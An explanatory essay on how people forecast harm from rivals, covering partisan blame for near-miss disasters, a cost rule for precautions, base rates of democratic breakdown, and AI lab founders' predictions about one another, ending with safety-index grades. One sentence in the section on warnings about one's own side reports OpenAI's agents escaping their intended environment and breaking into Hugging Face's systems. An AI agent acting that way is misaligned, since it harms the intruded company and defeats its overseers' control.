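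Only 11% of Democrats approved of redrawing maps early to benefit one party, and Bright Line Watch found no clear sign that approval depended on which party had tried it in a person's state. So Democrats in states where their party had tried it seem to have opposed the practice in general but made an exception for their own party's map, much as Krishnarajan's participants did. Among Republicans, 34% approved of the practice, so calling their own party's maps fair was less inconsistent.

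### Disasters that never happened

People can also blame a rival for things that didn't happen. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (Roese, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,927 Americans. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026), participants considered six imaginary catastrophes, including a North Korean nuclear attack and a pandemic that killed a third of the population. Some read that each disaster had come close to happening, and others read that it had been a distant possibility. Both groups then rated how much Donald Trump and Joe Biden deserved blame for nearly allowing it.

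People thought the disasters had come closer under the president they opposed, and they blamed him more. Reading that a disaster had nearly happened increased people's blame of both presidents, but more so of the one they opposed. The question implied that each president had nearly let the disaster happen, so the amount of blame means little. The difference between the presidents is more informative because people answered the same question about both. An earlier study, *Polarized imagination* by Epstude, Effron and Roese (2022), also found that people who oppose a leader blame him more for almost causing harm.

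The researchers also tested whether people would praise their own president more than the one they opposed for disasters that didn't happen, and found no such effect. Roese and colleagues suggest that people who oppose a leader think less about the disaster not happening and more about how close it came to happening.

Judging the same conduct more harshly in a rival can keep people from noticing that their predictions failed. Suppose a voter gives a 40% chance that a president she opposes will start a nuclear war within four years. No war occurs, so her squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.0001 for someone who said 1%. If she remembers the four years as a series of narrow escapes, she will feel she was nearly right and may say 40% again next time. If she also forgets equally narrow escapes under her own party's president, she won't notice that she is alarmed about only one side.

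She can also defend herself by imagining what would have happened under the other candidate. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (Effron, 2024) gives the example of Americans considering how the Covid-19 pandemic would have gone if Trump had won in 2020. Republicans tended to say "a whole lot better" and Democrats "a whole lot worse". No one can prove either answer, so both groups can keep the belief they started with.

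Still, some near misses are real. A president who brings two nuclear powers to the edge of war has taken a terrible risk even if both sides back down, and the good outcome doesn't prove that he was careful. A forecaster who wants near misses to count should define them beforehand, for example as both countries putting their nuclear forces on high alert, and then count them under presidents of both parties.

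## When is a warning worth heeding despite a record of false alarms?

People tend to exaggerate how dangerous their rivals are, so it makes sense to lower the forecasts of harm they make. But a lowered forecast can still be high enough to justify a precaution, depending on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it would prevent.

### Unequal costs

Suppose a rival will do some harm with probability *p*. A precaution costs *C* whether or not the harm is coming, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. On average the precaution saves *pL*, so it is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

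Little's correction for pessimism lowered one of the experts' forecasts about Trump's second term from 50% to 14%. A precaution that would prevent a loss ten times its cost is worth taking at either probability, because both are above 10%. Someone who took such a precaution against 100 separate threats, each with a 14% probability, would take it unnecessarily about 86 times. She would still prevent losses worth about 140 times the cost of one precaution while paying for 100, so counting only her false alarms would make sound decisions look foolish.

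The correction matters more when the precaution prevents less harm relative to its cost. A precaution that would prevent harm worth three times its cost is worth taking if the harm has a 50% chance of happening, but not if it has a 14% chance. The two forecasts lead to different decisions whenever the harm prevented would be between two and about seven times the cost.

This argument depends heavily on *L*, and people who overestimate the chance of harm may also overestimate its size. For example, American voters in 2020 greatly overestimated how much the choice of president would change unemployment. If a precaution averts a loss of five times its cost rather than ten, it is no longer worth taking at a probability of 14%. Blattman (2022), in *Why I do not expect a civil war in America*, recalls a talk whose warning of financial disaster partly came true. A few years later the United States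 had a severe recession, but it was far milder than Argentina's collapse.

A large enough *L* also seems to justify precautions against almost anything. If a rival might destroy the country, even a one-in-10,000 chance can look intolerable. But a drastic precaution might carry the same risk, and an alarmed partisan is unlikely to look for it.

### Was the disaster prevented?

A warning can prevent what it predicts. If people warn that a president will defy the courts, and officials prepare so well that he doesn't try, the warning counts as a false alarm even though it did some good.

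Believers can say "it was prevented" after any failed prediction. If they would say it as readily about an imaginary danger as about a real one, the claim is no evidence that the danger was real. They need evidence that would probably be missing if there had been no danger.

A failed attempt to do what a warning predicted is the best evidence that the warning was worth heeding. In August 2024, opposition politicians in South Korea warned that President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing to declare martial law, and his office dismissed the idea. He declared it on December 3. Legislators pushed their way into the parliament building and voted it down within hours. The V-Dem Institute now counts South Korea among the countries that have halted a democratic decline. The danger was real, though it is harder to tell whether the earlier warnings helped legislators react so quickly.

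Italy is a less clear case. Opponents of Silvio Berlusconi feared for Italian democracy, and it survived his governments of 2001–2006 and 2008–2011. The constitutional court struck down two laws that would have shielded him from prosecution while in office. This supports the claim that the court prevented an abuse of power, but not that it prevented a dictatorship, because a politician who wants to avoid a trial doesn't necessarily want to abolish elections.

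When no leader visibly tried to dismantle democracy, comparisons between countries can help show whether something prevented it. In *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, Weyland (2024) found that only seven of 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 led to authoritarian rule. He credits institutional checks and opposition mobilization for democracy's survival in most of the other cases. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, he argues that populists destroy democracy only where institutions are weak and the leader benefits from either a crisis he can resolve or an extraordinary windfall. If similar leaders succeed where checks are weak and fail where they are strong, the checks probably prevented some authoritarian takeovers. That doesn't show that warnings did, because most of the courts and parliaments existed long before the warnings.

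A forecaster who expects people to act on her warning can make two forecasts beforehand, one for what will happen if they take a particular precaution and one for what will happen if they don't. If they take it and the rival behaves well, she can't claim the second forecast was right, but nobody can accuse her of inventing the excuse afterwards that the precaution prevented the harm.

### What 20 quiet elections can show

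A warning about a small risk can be accurate before every election even if the disaster never happens. Suppose each presidential election has an independent 1% chance of producing a government that ends democracy. The chance that none of 20 elections, spanning about 80 years, produces such a government is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Voters who heard the warning each time may still conclude that it was baseless.

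If the true risk were 0.1% per election, the chance of 20 elections without a catastrophe would be 98%, which is not much higher than the 82% chance if the risk were 1%. Someone who initially found the two risks equally plausible should still think, after 20 such elections, that there is a 45% chance the risk is 1%.

The same record is much better evidence against large risks than small ones. If each election carried a 14% risk of dictatorship, 20 quiet elections in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. If the risk were 50%, the chance would be about one in a million. So the record refutes a partisan's estimate of 50% but is almost useless against an estimate of 1%. It would take about 300 quiet elections to make a 1% risk as implausible as 20 make a 14% risk.

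Researchers can get a longer record by combining data from many countries. A model described by Good Authority, a political science site, put the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States in 2016 at less than one in 3,000 a year. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a post on the blog Skeptonomics, criticizes an even lower estimate by the political scientist Adam Przeworski. It points out that a recession or a wave of protests can affect many countries at once, so 1,076 years of democracy in different countries amount to far fewer independent observations. The post suggests a starting estimate of 0.2% to 1% a year. That range is partly guesswork, but the objection is sound, so very small estimates deserve less confidence than the number of observations suggests.

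### How often do elected governments end democracy?

Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024), in *Walking the Talk*, used V-Dem data on 771 occasions between 1970 and 2018 when a party won or kept control of the government in a democracy. In 92 of these cases (12%), the country was in substantial democratic decline the following year.

Many of these declines end in breakdown, meaning that the country stops being a democracy. V-Dem's 2026 report counts 44 countries in decline at the end of 2025, of which 28 were democracies when the decline began. Fifteen of the 28 (54%) have broken down. Eight of the other 13 were added to the list only this year or last, so the share may rise. But the count leaves out declines that have ended, including South Korea's recovery and Türkiye's slide into stable autocracy. It also includes some declines that elected leaders didn't cause, such as Niger's, where the army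 overthrew the elected president in 2023. Over the past 120 years, only about 20% of democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown, according to research that Medzihorsky and Lindberg cite.

Multiplying the 12% by a breakdown rate of 54% to 80% suggests that 6% to 10% of election wins are part of a decline that ends democracy. This estimate is rough because a long decline can span several elections and be counted more than once.

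The risk to democracy depends on the leader and the country. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018) found that 23% of populist leaders presided over democratic backsliding, compared with 6% of other elected leaders. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) found that rich democracies and long-established ones break down much less often, and that the estimated risk for the United States was far below that of any democracy that had failed. A partisan in an old, rich democracy should therefore start with an estimate well below 6% and raise it only on evidence about the particular rival.

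### Three warnings that proved right

Evidence about a particular leader, such as what he says he will do, can matter more than the base rate. According to Good Authority, one model puts the risk in Germany in 1932 at less than 3%, even though that is 78 times higher than the American risk in 2016. The estimate used Germany's income, growth, political history and neighbors, but not what Adolf Hitler said he would do.

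Hitler had tried to seize power by force in 1923. In 1930 he told a court that his party would take power legally and then reshape the state as it saw fit. In the 1932 presidential election, the Communists campaigned on the slogan that a vote for Hitler was a vote for war. They were right, but they had spent years calling the moderate Social Democrats "social fascists", so a voter who checked their record would have had good reason to distrust them. Hitler's conservative partners underestimated the danger. Franz von Papen, who helped make him chancellor in January 1933, assured a worried colleague that they would soon have Hitler boxed in.

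Some of the prescient warnings about Hitler were invented. Historians now regard as a legend the 1933 letter in which General Erich Ludendorff, who had marched with Hitler in 1923, supposedly warned President Hindenburg that Hitler would lead Germany into the abyss. Germany's democracy was also only 14 years old, so its collapse is a poor guide to how an old democracy would fare. The American Interest's *Resilient Democracies* (2018) calls the historical analogies in recent warnings about Western democracy mainly false.

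Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992. Before the 1998 presidential election, his opponents warned that he would rule as an autocrat, and the two main established parties abandoned their own candidates at the last minute to back his strongest rival. Chávez won, replaced the constitution and took control of the courts. Venezuela's score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10 and treats anything below 6 as less than a full democracy, fell from 8 when he came to power to −4 when he died in 2013. Gabriel García Márquez, who flew with Chávez shortly before the inauguration, wrote that he might save his country or become just another despot. Uncertainty was reasonable then, and a 30% forecast of dictatorship would have justified many precautions.

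Hungary is the most recent of the three. In 2009, the year before he returned to power, Viktor Orbán told supporters that winning and keeping control took money, ideology and votes (Szelényi, 2026, *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*). By 2011 the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele was warning that his new constitution removed the checks on his party, Fidesz. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that its multiparty elections are not free and fair enough for a democracy. Freedom House didn't downgrade Hungary to "partly free" until 2019, although the opposition and press had criticized Orbán loudly for years (Svolik, 2019, *Polarization versus Democracy*). Anyone who used that rating to score the early warnings in 2015 would have counted them as false alarms.

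Anyone who predicted that Orbán could never lose an election was wrong. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats, against 36.7% and 52 seats for Orbán's Fidesz, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report from an advocacy network. Carothers (2026) judged in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* that by September the new government was moving energetically to rebuild democracy.

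The recovery may not last. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) found that nearly 90% of countries that had lost and regained democracy since 1994 failed to hold their recovered level of democracy for five years. Sixteen years of Orbán did grave harm, but a forecast of permanent dictatorship would still have overstated *L*.

### Has anyone tested the warning signs?

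In hindsight, all three leaders gave signs of danger, but such signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) says that democracy's current difficulties were "predictable, if not widely predicted", but nobody can score that claim as a forecast.

Medzihorsky and Lindberg ran the most direct test. They used four signs based on a list that the political scientist Juan Linz published in 1978: weak commitment to the democratic process, demonizing opponents, encouraging violence, and disrespect for minority rights. V-Dem's experts rated parties on each sign before each election, and the researchers combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 1. They classified parties scoring above 0.43 as "anti-pluralist".

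| Winner of the election | Cases | In democratic decline a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-pluralist party | 193 | 56 (29%) |
| Other party | 578 | 36 (6%) |

Given one win that preceded a decline and one that didn't, the index ranks the first as riskier 79% of the time, compared with 66% for a measure of populism and 50% for guessing. Tolerance of violence and weak commitment to democracy were the most informative signs. Demonizing opponents added less, except at extreme levels. One version of the list of warning signs includes calling a rival an existential threat, so a politician who makes catastrophic predictions may be giving voters a reason to worry about him.

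The signs still produce many false alarms. In 71% of the anti-pluralist wins, no decline was under way a year later. Berlusconi's party, for example, scored 0.72 in 2001. Greece's left-wing Syriza scored 0.53 before it won in 2015, but V-Dem dates the country's decline from 2020, after Syriza had lost power to its conservative rivals. The signs also miss real dangers. Bulgaria's GERB scored only 0.13 when it took power in 2009 and then put loyalists in charge of media outlets and anti-corruption agencies.

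The test also relies on ratings that V-Dem published in 2020, so an expert judging Chávez's 1998 campaign knew what he had gone on to do. His party's score of 0.95 may partly reflect that knowledge. Treisman makes the same objection to V-Dem's ratings of political polarization, because an expert who knows that a democracy collapsed will tend to remember it as divided. V-Dem's experts also supplied the ratings of democratic decline. When Medzihorsky and Lindberg measured decline with Polity scores instead, the results mostly pointed the same way but were much less certain.

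Ratings of recent parties offer a fairer test. Jair Bolsonaro's party in Brazil scored 0.95 in 2018, and after losing the 2022 election he tried to stay in power. The Republicans scored 0.69 in 2016, well before the sharp fall in American democracy ratings in 2025. Both ratings fit what happened later, but two cases are too few to show how often the index would be right about new governments.

Researchers could also avoid hindsight by rating documents written at the time. Häge's *The rise and spread of anti-pluralist ideas* applies this method to German party manifestos from between the wars. But manifestos can mislead. In 2017 the far-right Alternative for Germany praised democracy in its manifesto far more than Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats did in theirs.

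Past conduct in office can be falsely reassuring. Orbán was prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and left office when he lost. Poland's Law and Justice party scored 0.23 when it first took power in 2005 and 0.71 when it returned in 2015, after which it undermined the courts. A clean record is better evidence when the rival still holds the same views and faces the same checks. Weyland's work supports treating weak checks as a warning sign, but he derived his conditions from past cases, so they also need testing on new ones.

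Nobody seems to have systematically tested how accurate warnings from a rival's former allies are. Their warnings should be informative, because they know the leader and share many of his aims, so bias toward their own side should make them reluctant to speak. But they may also have grudges or ambitions. Francisco Arias Cárdenas, who had helped lead the 1992 coup, ran against Chávez in 2000 and later rejoined his side. Magyar was a Fidesz insider, but he broke with the party publicly only in 2024, far too late to serve as an early warning.

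### When the precaution is to strike first

The cost rule works best for precautions that don't threaten the rival, such as training election observers. If the precaution is to break the rules before the rival does, *C* must include the harm from the rival's response.

If a rival has a 14% chance of doing the harm, a precaution that sacrifices 1 to prevent a loss of 10 saves 1.4 on average, for a net gain of 0.4. But there is an 86% chance that the rival would have kept the rules. If striking first gives such a rival even a 5% chance of retaliating and causing a loss of 10, the average loss rises by 0.43 (0.86 × 0.05 × 10), which more than cancels the gain. In a real conflict, the chance of retaliation would probably be much higher.

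Chávez's opponents were right about the danger he posed, but they made it worse by staging a coup. In April 2002, military officers removed him, and a business leader declared himself president and dissolved the legislature and the supreme court. Chávez was back within two days. He then purged the armed forces, and could point to a real coup whenever he accused his opponents of plotting.

An aspiring dictator can use the same reasoning. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, Hitler's government claimed that a Communist uprising was imminent and suspended civil liberties. Germans who believed this warning about the Communists helped the Nazis destroy German democracy.

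Magyar's government now faces a milder version of this problem. Orbán's loyalists still hold many offices, and Szelényi argues that Magyar must undo the damage quickly, keep populists from returning and respect constitutional norms at the same time. Bianchi and colleagues warn that breaking rules to remove loyalists faster can weaken respect for the law and lead to another decline. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele (2026) thinks undoing the damage is harder than defeating Orbán was. The government has promised to draft a new constitution with citizens' participation over 12 to 18 months, and then hold a referendum. Orbán's allies will have time to obstruct this process, but the next government will have less excuse to discard the resulting constitution.

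## What have AI labs predicted about one another, and what happened?

Several founders of leading AI labs feared what a rival would do with the technology, so they set out to build it themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case because a lawsuit and the company's replies to it made its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

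On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis. Altman proposed a nonprofit, and a month later suggested a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. The board would decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious what was good for the world. Musk agreed, and neither man remarked that the plan would also put great power in a few hands.

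OpenAI launched that December. Within weeks, someone whose name is redacted in the emails warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to release its AI research openly might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Three days later, in an email urging Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, to offer recruits more pay, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said that if it won, it would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He didn't say what DeepMind had done to show such a philosophy.

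By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have "initial control", although he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018.

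OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to choose emails that made him look bad. But in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment and didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive.

### Scoring the founders' forecasts

The founders made forecasts about their own lab as well as their rivals, and some had deadlines or conditions.

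| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Musk, February 2016: DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" in two to three years will probably pass 10%, perhaps not 50% | DeepMind didn't create one in that time |
| Sutskever, July 2017: robotics "should be completely solved" within three years | Nobody solved it |
| Brockman, January 2018: OpenAI is uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years | Nobody solved it |
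| Musk, January 2018: without drastic action, everyone but Google will be irrelevant | OpenAI changed course and took the lead |
| Musk, December 2018: without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google is 0% | OpenAI raised billions of dollars |

If "a deep mind" meant human-level AI, Musk's 2016 forecast has a squared error between 0.01 and 0.25, depending on which probability in his range he would have chosen. That is a respectable score, but a single forecast is weak evidence of accuracy.

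OpenAI, not Google, took the lead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, in which Hassabis doubts that building ever larger models will work and loses ground to the people who believed it would. But Altman's 2015 warning was about a world without OpenAI. OpenAI hired Sutskever away from Google and then pushed the field to move faster, so its founding may be one reason that Google didn't come first, though there is no way to test this.

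Musk's two 2018 predictions about OpenAI both came with conditions, so it is a little unfair to count them in what OpenAI's lawyer, after the 2026 trial, called his "long history of very bad predictions" about the company. Musk said that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023. Musk was about right on the amount, but OpenAI survived without getting it immediately.

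Judging by Hassabis's conduct, the fear of him looks exaggerated. According to VandeHei, Hassabis imagined that a lab governed by scientists and global leaders would develop advanced AI and show it to the public only after solving the big problems. Someone who dislikes concentrated power could reasonably object to that plan, but it wouldn't have one man rule the world. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes him as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. Google has mostly behaved like a large company with products to sell. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

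Sutskever and Brockman predicted that Musk would keep absolute control if the company came close to AGI. Their prediction remains untested because they turned down the structure that would have given him that control. His demands in the negotiation were decent evidence for their view, but he had also proposed a board that could outvote him.

The founders did worst when they predicted their own conduct. In his first email Altman said that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", but in 2026 the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. At its launch, OpenAI's founders described it as free from any obligation to make money, but Brockman has since testified that his stake in its for-profit arm may be worth more than $20 billion. They seem to have expected commercial pressure to corrupt Google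 but not OpenAI. Own-side bias could explain this error, but so could inexperience with how much the research would cost.

The prediction of catastrophe is unresolved. The founders feared that one lab or one person would control AGI before anyone else had it. In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI arriving, but several companies were competing to build it. No one has gained the sole control the founders feared, so the absence of an AI dictatorship doesn't count against their prediction.

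OpenAI's defenders could say its founding prevented a Google monopoly, but they would need evidence that Google was heading for one and that no other competitor would have appeared. Even if they had it, competition might protect people from a dictator while making it harder for any lab to slow down and check that its systems are safe.

### Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the technology behind ChatGPT. He left OpenAI in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. His public explanation for leaving has become harsher over time. In a July 2023 interview, printed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that the group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving as they got larger, and that size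 alone wouldn't give a model good values. They trusted one another and wanted to work together.

By June 2026 Amodei was saying that disagreements over safety were "not sufficient to leave". In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he blamed distrust, dishonesty and leaders whose values were "not what they say they are". This is compatible with his earlier account. As chief executive of a new company, he had reasons to be polite in 2023, and by 2026 he also had reasons to be harsh because the companies were racing to go public.

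A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, found that the founders left over power, credit and old grievances as well as safety. Amodei was angry when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him, and he fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said he would only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times article quoted by Willison, reported that the group had first tried to persuade the board to push Altman out.

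The two sides also disagree about a fundraising idea from 2017, known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". In the Journal's account, Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, and Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason. According to *一场改变AI格局的决裂*, Long Yue's Chinese summary of an article by Roose, Amodei emailed colleagues in December 2017 to warn that the plan would make an arms race worse. OpenAI told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

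PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes a fuller recollection from Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, who described a scheme in which countries would find it dangerous not to pay. OpenAI dropped the idea, so Amodei's forecast was never tested. The email is still good evidence that he had serious objections three years before he had a rival company to promote.

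In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which do good by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which study the dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic may not have kept to that mix. On June 1, 2026, it announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public, a week before OpenAI did.

Anthropic also seems to have sped up the rival it distrusted. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to release a competing one quickly, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later.

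Amodei puts the chance that AI leads to the collapse of civilization at 10% to 25%, and says that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that things would "go wrong". Neither forecast has a deadline or includes an estimate of the risk without Anthropic, so they can't be used to judge whether founding the company was a good idea.

### Musk starts again

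Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. That month he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was teaching its AI to lie. He wanted to build an AI that sought the truth, and argued that one trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. When he presented xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic.

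This is much the same reasoning as in Altman's 2015 email, with OpenAI now in Google's place. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* jokes that Musk wants AI to slow down unless he is in charge. That may be right about his motives, but his position isn't contradictory, because a person can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

### What the 2026 trial left undecided

Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. His lawyers argued that the two men couldn't be trusted with a for-profit AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was trying to sabotage a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people didn't want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". On Musk's third day of testimony, she stopped him from arguing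 that AI could cause human extinction, because the case wasn't about that.

The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, and nobody ruled on whether it had neglected safety. The verdict is therefore no evidence about which man was right to distrust the other.

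### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The quarrel between OpenAI and Anthropic became much more public in February 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to show ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, bought Super Bowl airtime for commercials in which an AI adviser interrupted personal advice to sell something. The commercials had titles such as "Betrayal" and the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

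Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl ads "clearly dishonest" and said that OpenAI would never run ads that way. He also said that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who couldn't pay. Daniela Amodei said the campaign wasn't about OpenAI, which is hard to believe. Goldman's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (2026) calls it an obvious jab.

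Most of these claims can be checked. OpenAI did begin testing ads, as Anthropic said. Anyone can examine whether ChatGPT's ads interrupt or influence its advice, and whether Claude stays ad-free. Altman's point about access has some merit, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and Claude had far fewer, but Claude also has a free version.

A more serious dispute followed over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal. Altman said the deal had similar limits, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force.

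Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Axios reports that the rivals who replaced Anthropic accepted the "all lawful use" terms it had refused.

Both companies' descriptions of the deal could be partly true, since a contract can mention surveillance and still forbid only what the law already forbids. Evidence on whether OpenAI could refuse a legal use that crosses one of its limits, and whether it ever does, would help settle the disagreement. Amodei's claim that OpenAI's messaging is "an example of who they really are" is harder to test, because a company might describe a deal too favorably either out of dishonesty or because it sincerely believes its limits will hold.

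Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Altman has accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". Each can point to promises the other has weakened. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. Anthropic had promised to hold back a new model if it didn't know how to make it safe, but in early 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally. Changes to written policies are much better evidence than insults, but independent tests of the models are a better guide to which company's products are safer.

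The accusations of dishonesty deserve more scrutiny than the other attacks on character because some concern particular events. The Journal reports that Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, while telling those two that they could fire him. Altman also accused the Amodeis of plotting against him and said that a senior colleague had told him so. Daniela called in the colleague, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The Amodeis may remember these events in a way that favors them, but Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman in 2017, when they were his partners. Their doubts make it less likely that rivalry alone explains the distrust, but they don't establish that OpenAI would handle powerful AI worse than Anthropic would.

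Amodei sees at least one rival, Hassabis, as trustworthy. He told Chang that he had known Hassabis for 15 years and that their companies swap safety ideas all the time. His trust in a competitor is some evidence against the dictator theory, but that evidence is weaker because Anthropic buys computing power from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated by testing each other's models for safety.

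### Warnings about one's own side

Some of the most useful warnings come from people criticizing their own employer, because bias toward their own side should make them less critical. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote in 2024 that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had just resigned and soon joined Anthropic, so a skeptic could still suspect him of taking sides.

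That suspicion is harder to hold about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he was leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed with him and kept his job. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

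The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The previous month, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused parts of its development as a result. Pachocki's criticism included his own lab, and a recent failure there explains it, so his warning is more credible than a claim that only a competitor is dangerous.

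A request for everyone to slow down can still be self-serving. A lab loses little by asking if nobody acts on the request, and rules that freeze the field would benefit whichever lab is ahead. Bores says technology companies have long called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replies that the company is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

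Still, a rule that binds every lab would ease the subversion dilemma, because no lab would have to fear being the only one to stop. If OpenAI's leaders want such a rule, they could start by supporting the mandatory audits the company has opposed.

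## Do independent tests support labs' claims to be safer than their rivals?

Independent tests show large differences between some AI companies, but only small and uncertain ones between OpenAI and Anthropic, which accuse each other most loudly. The results also depend on whether the tester grades a company's policies or observes how its models behave.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how they test for dangerous abilities and how they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit, gathered mostly public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points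 and an F as 0. The table compares the scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Company | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D− | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | not graded |
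| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

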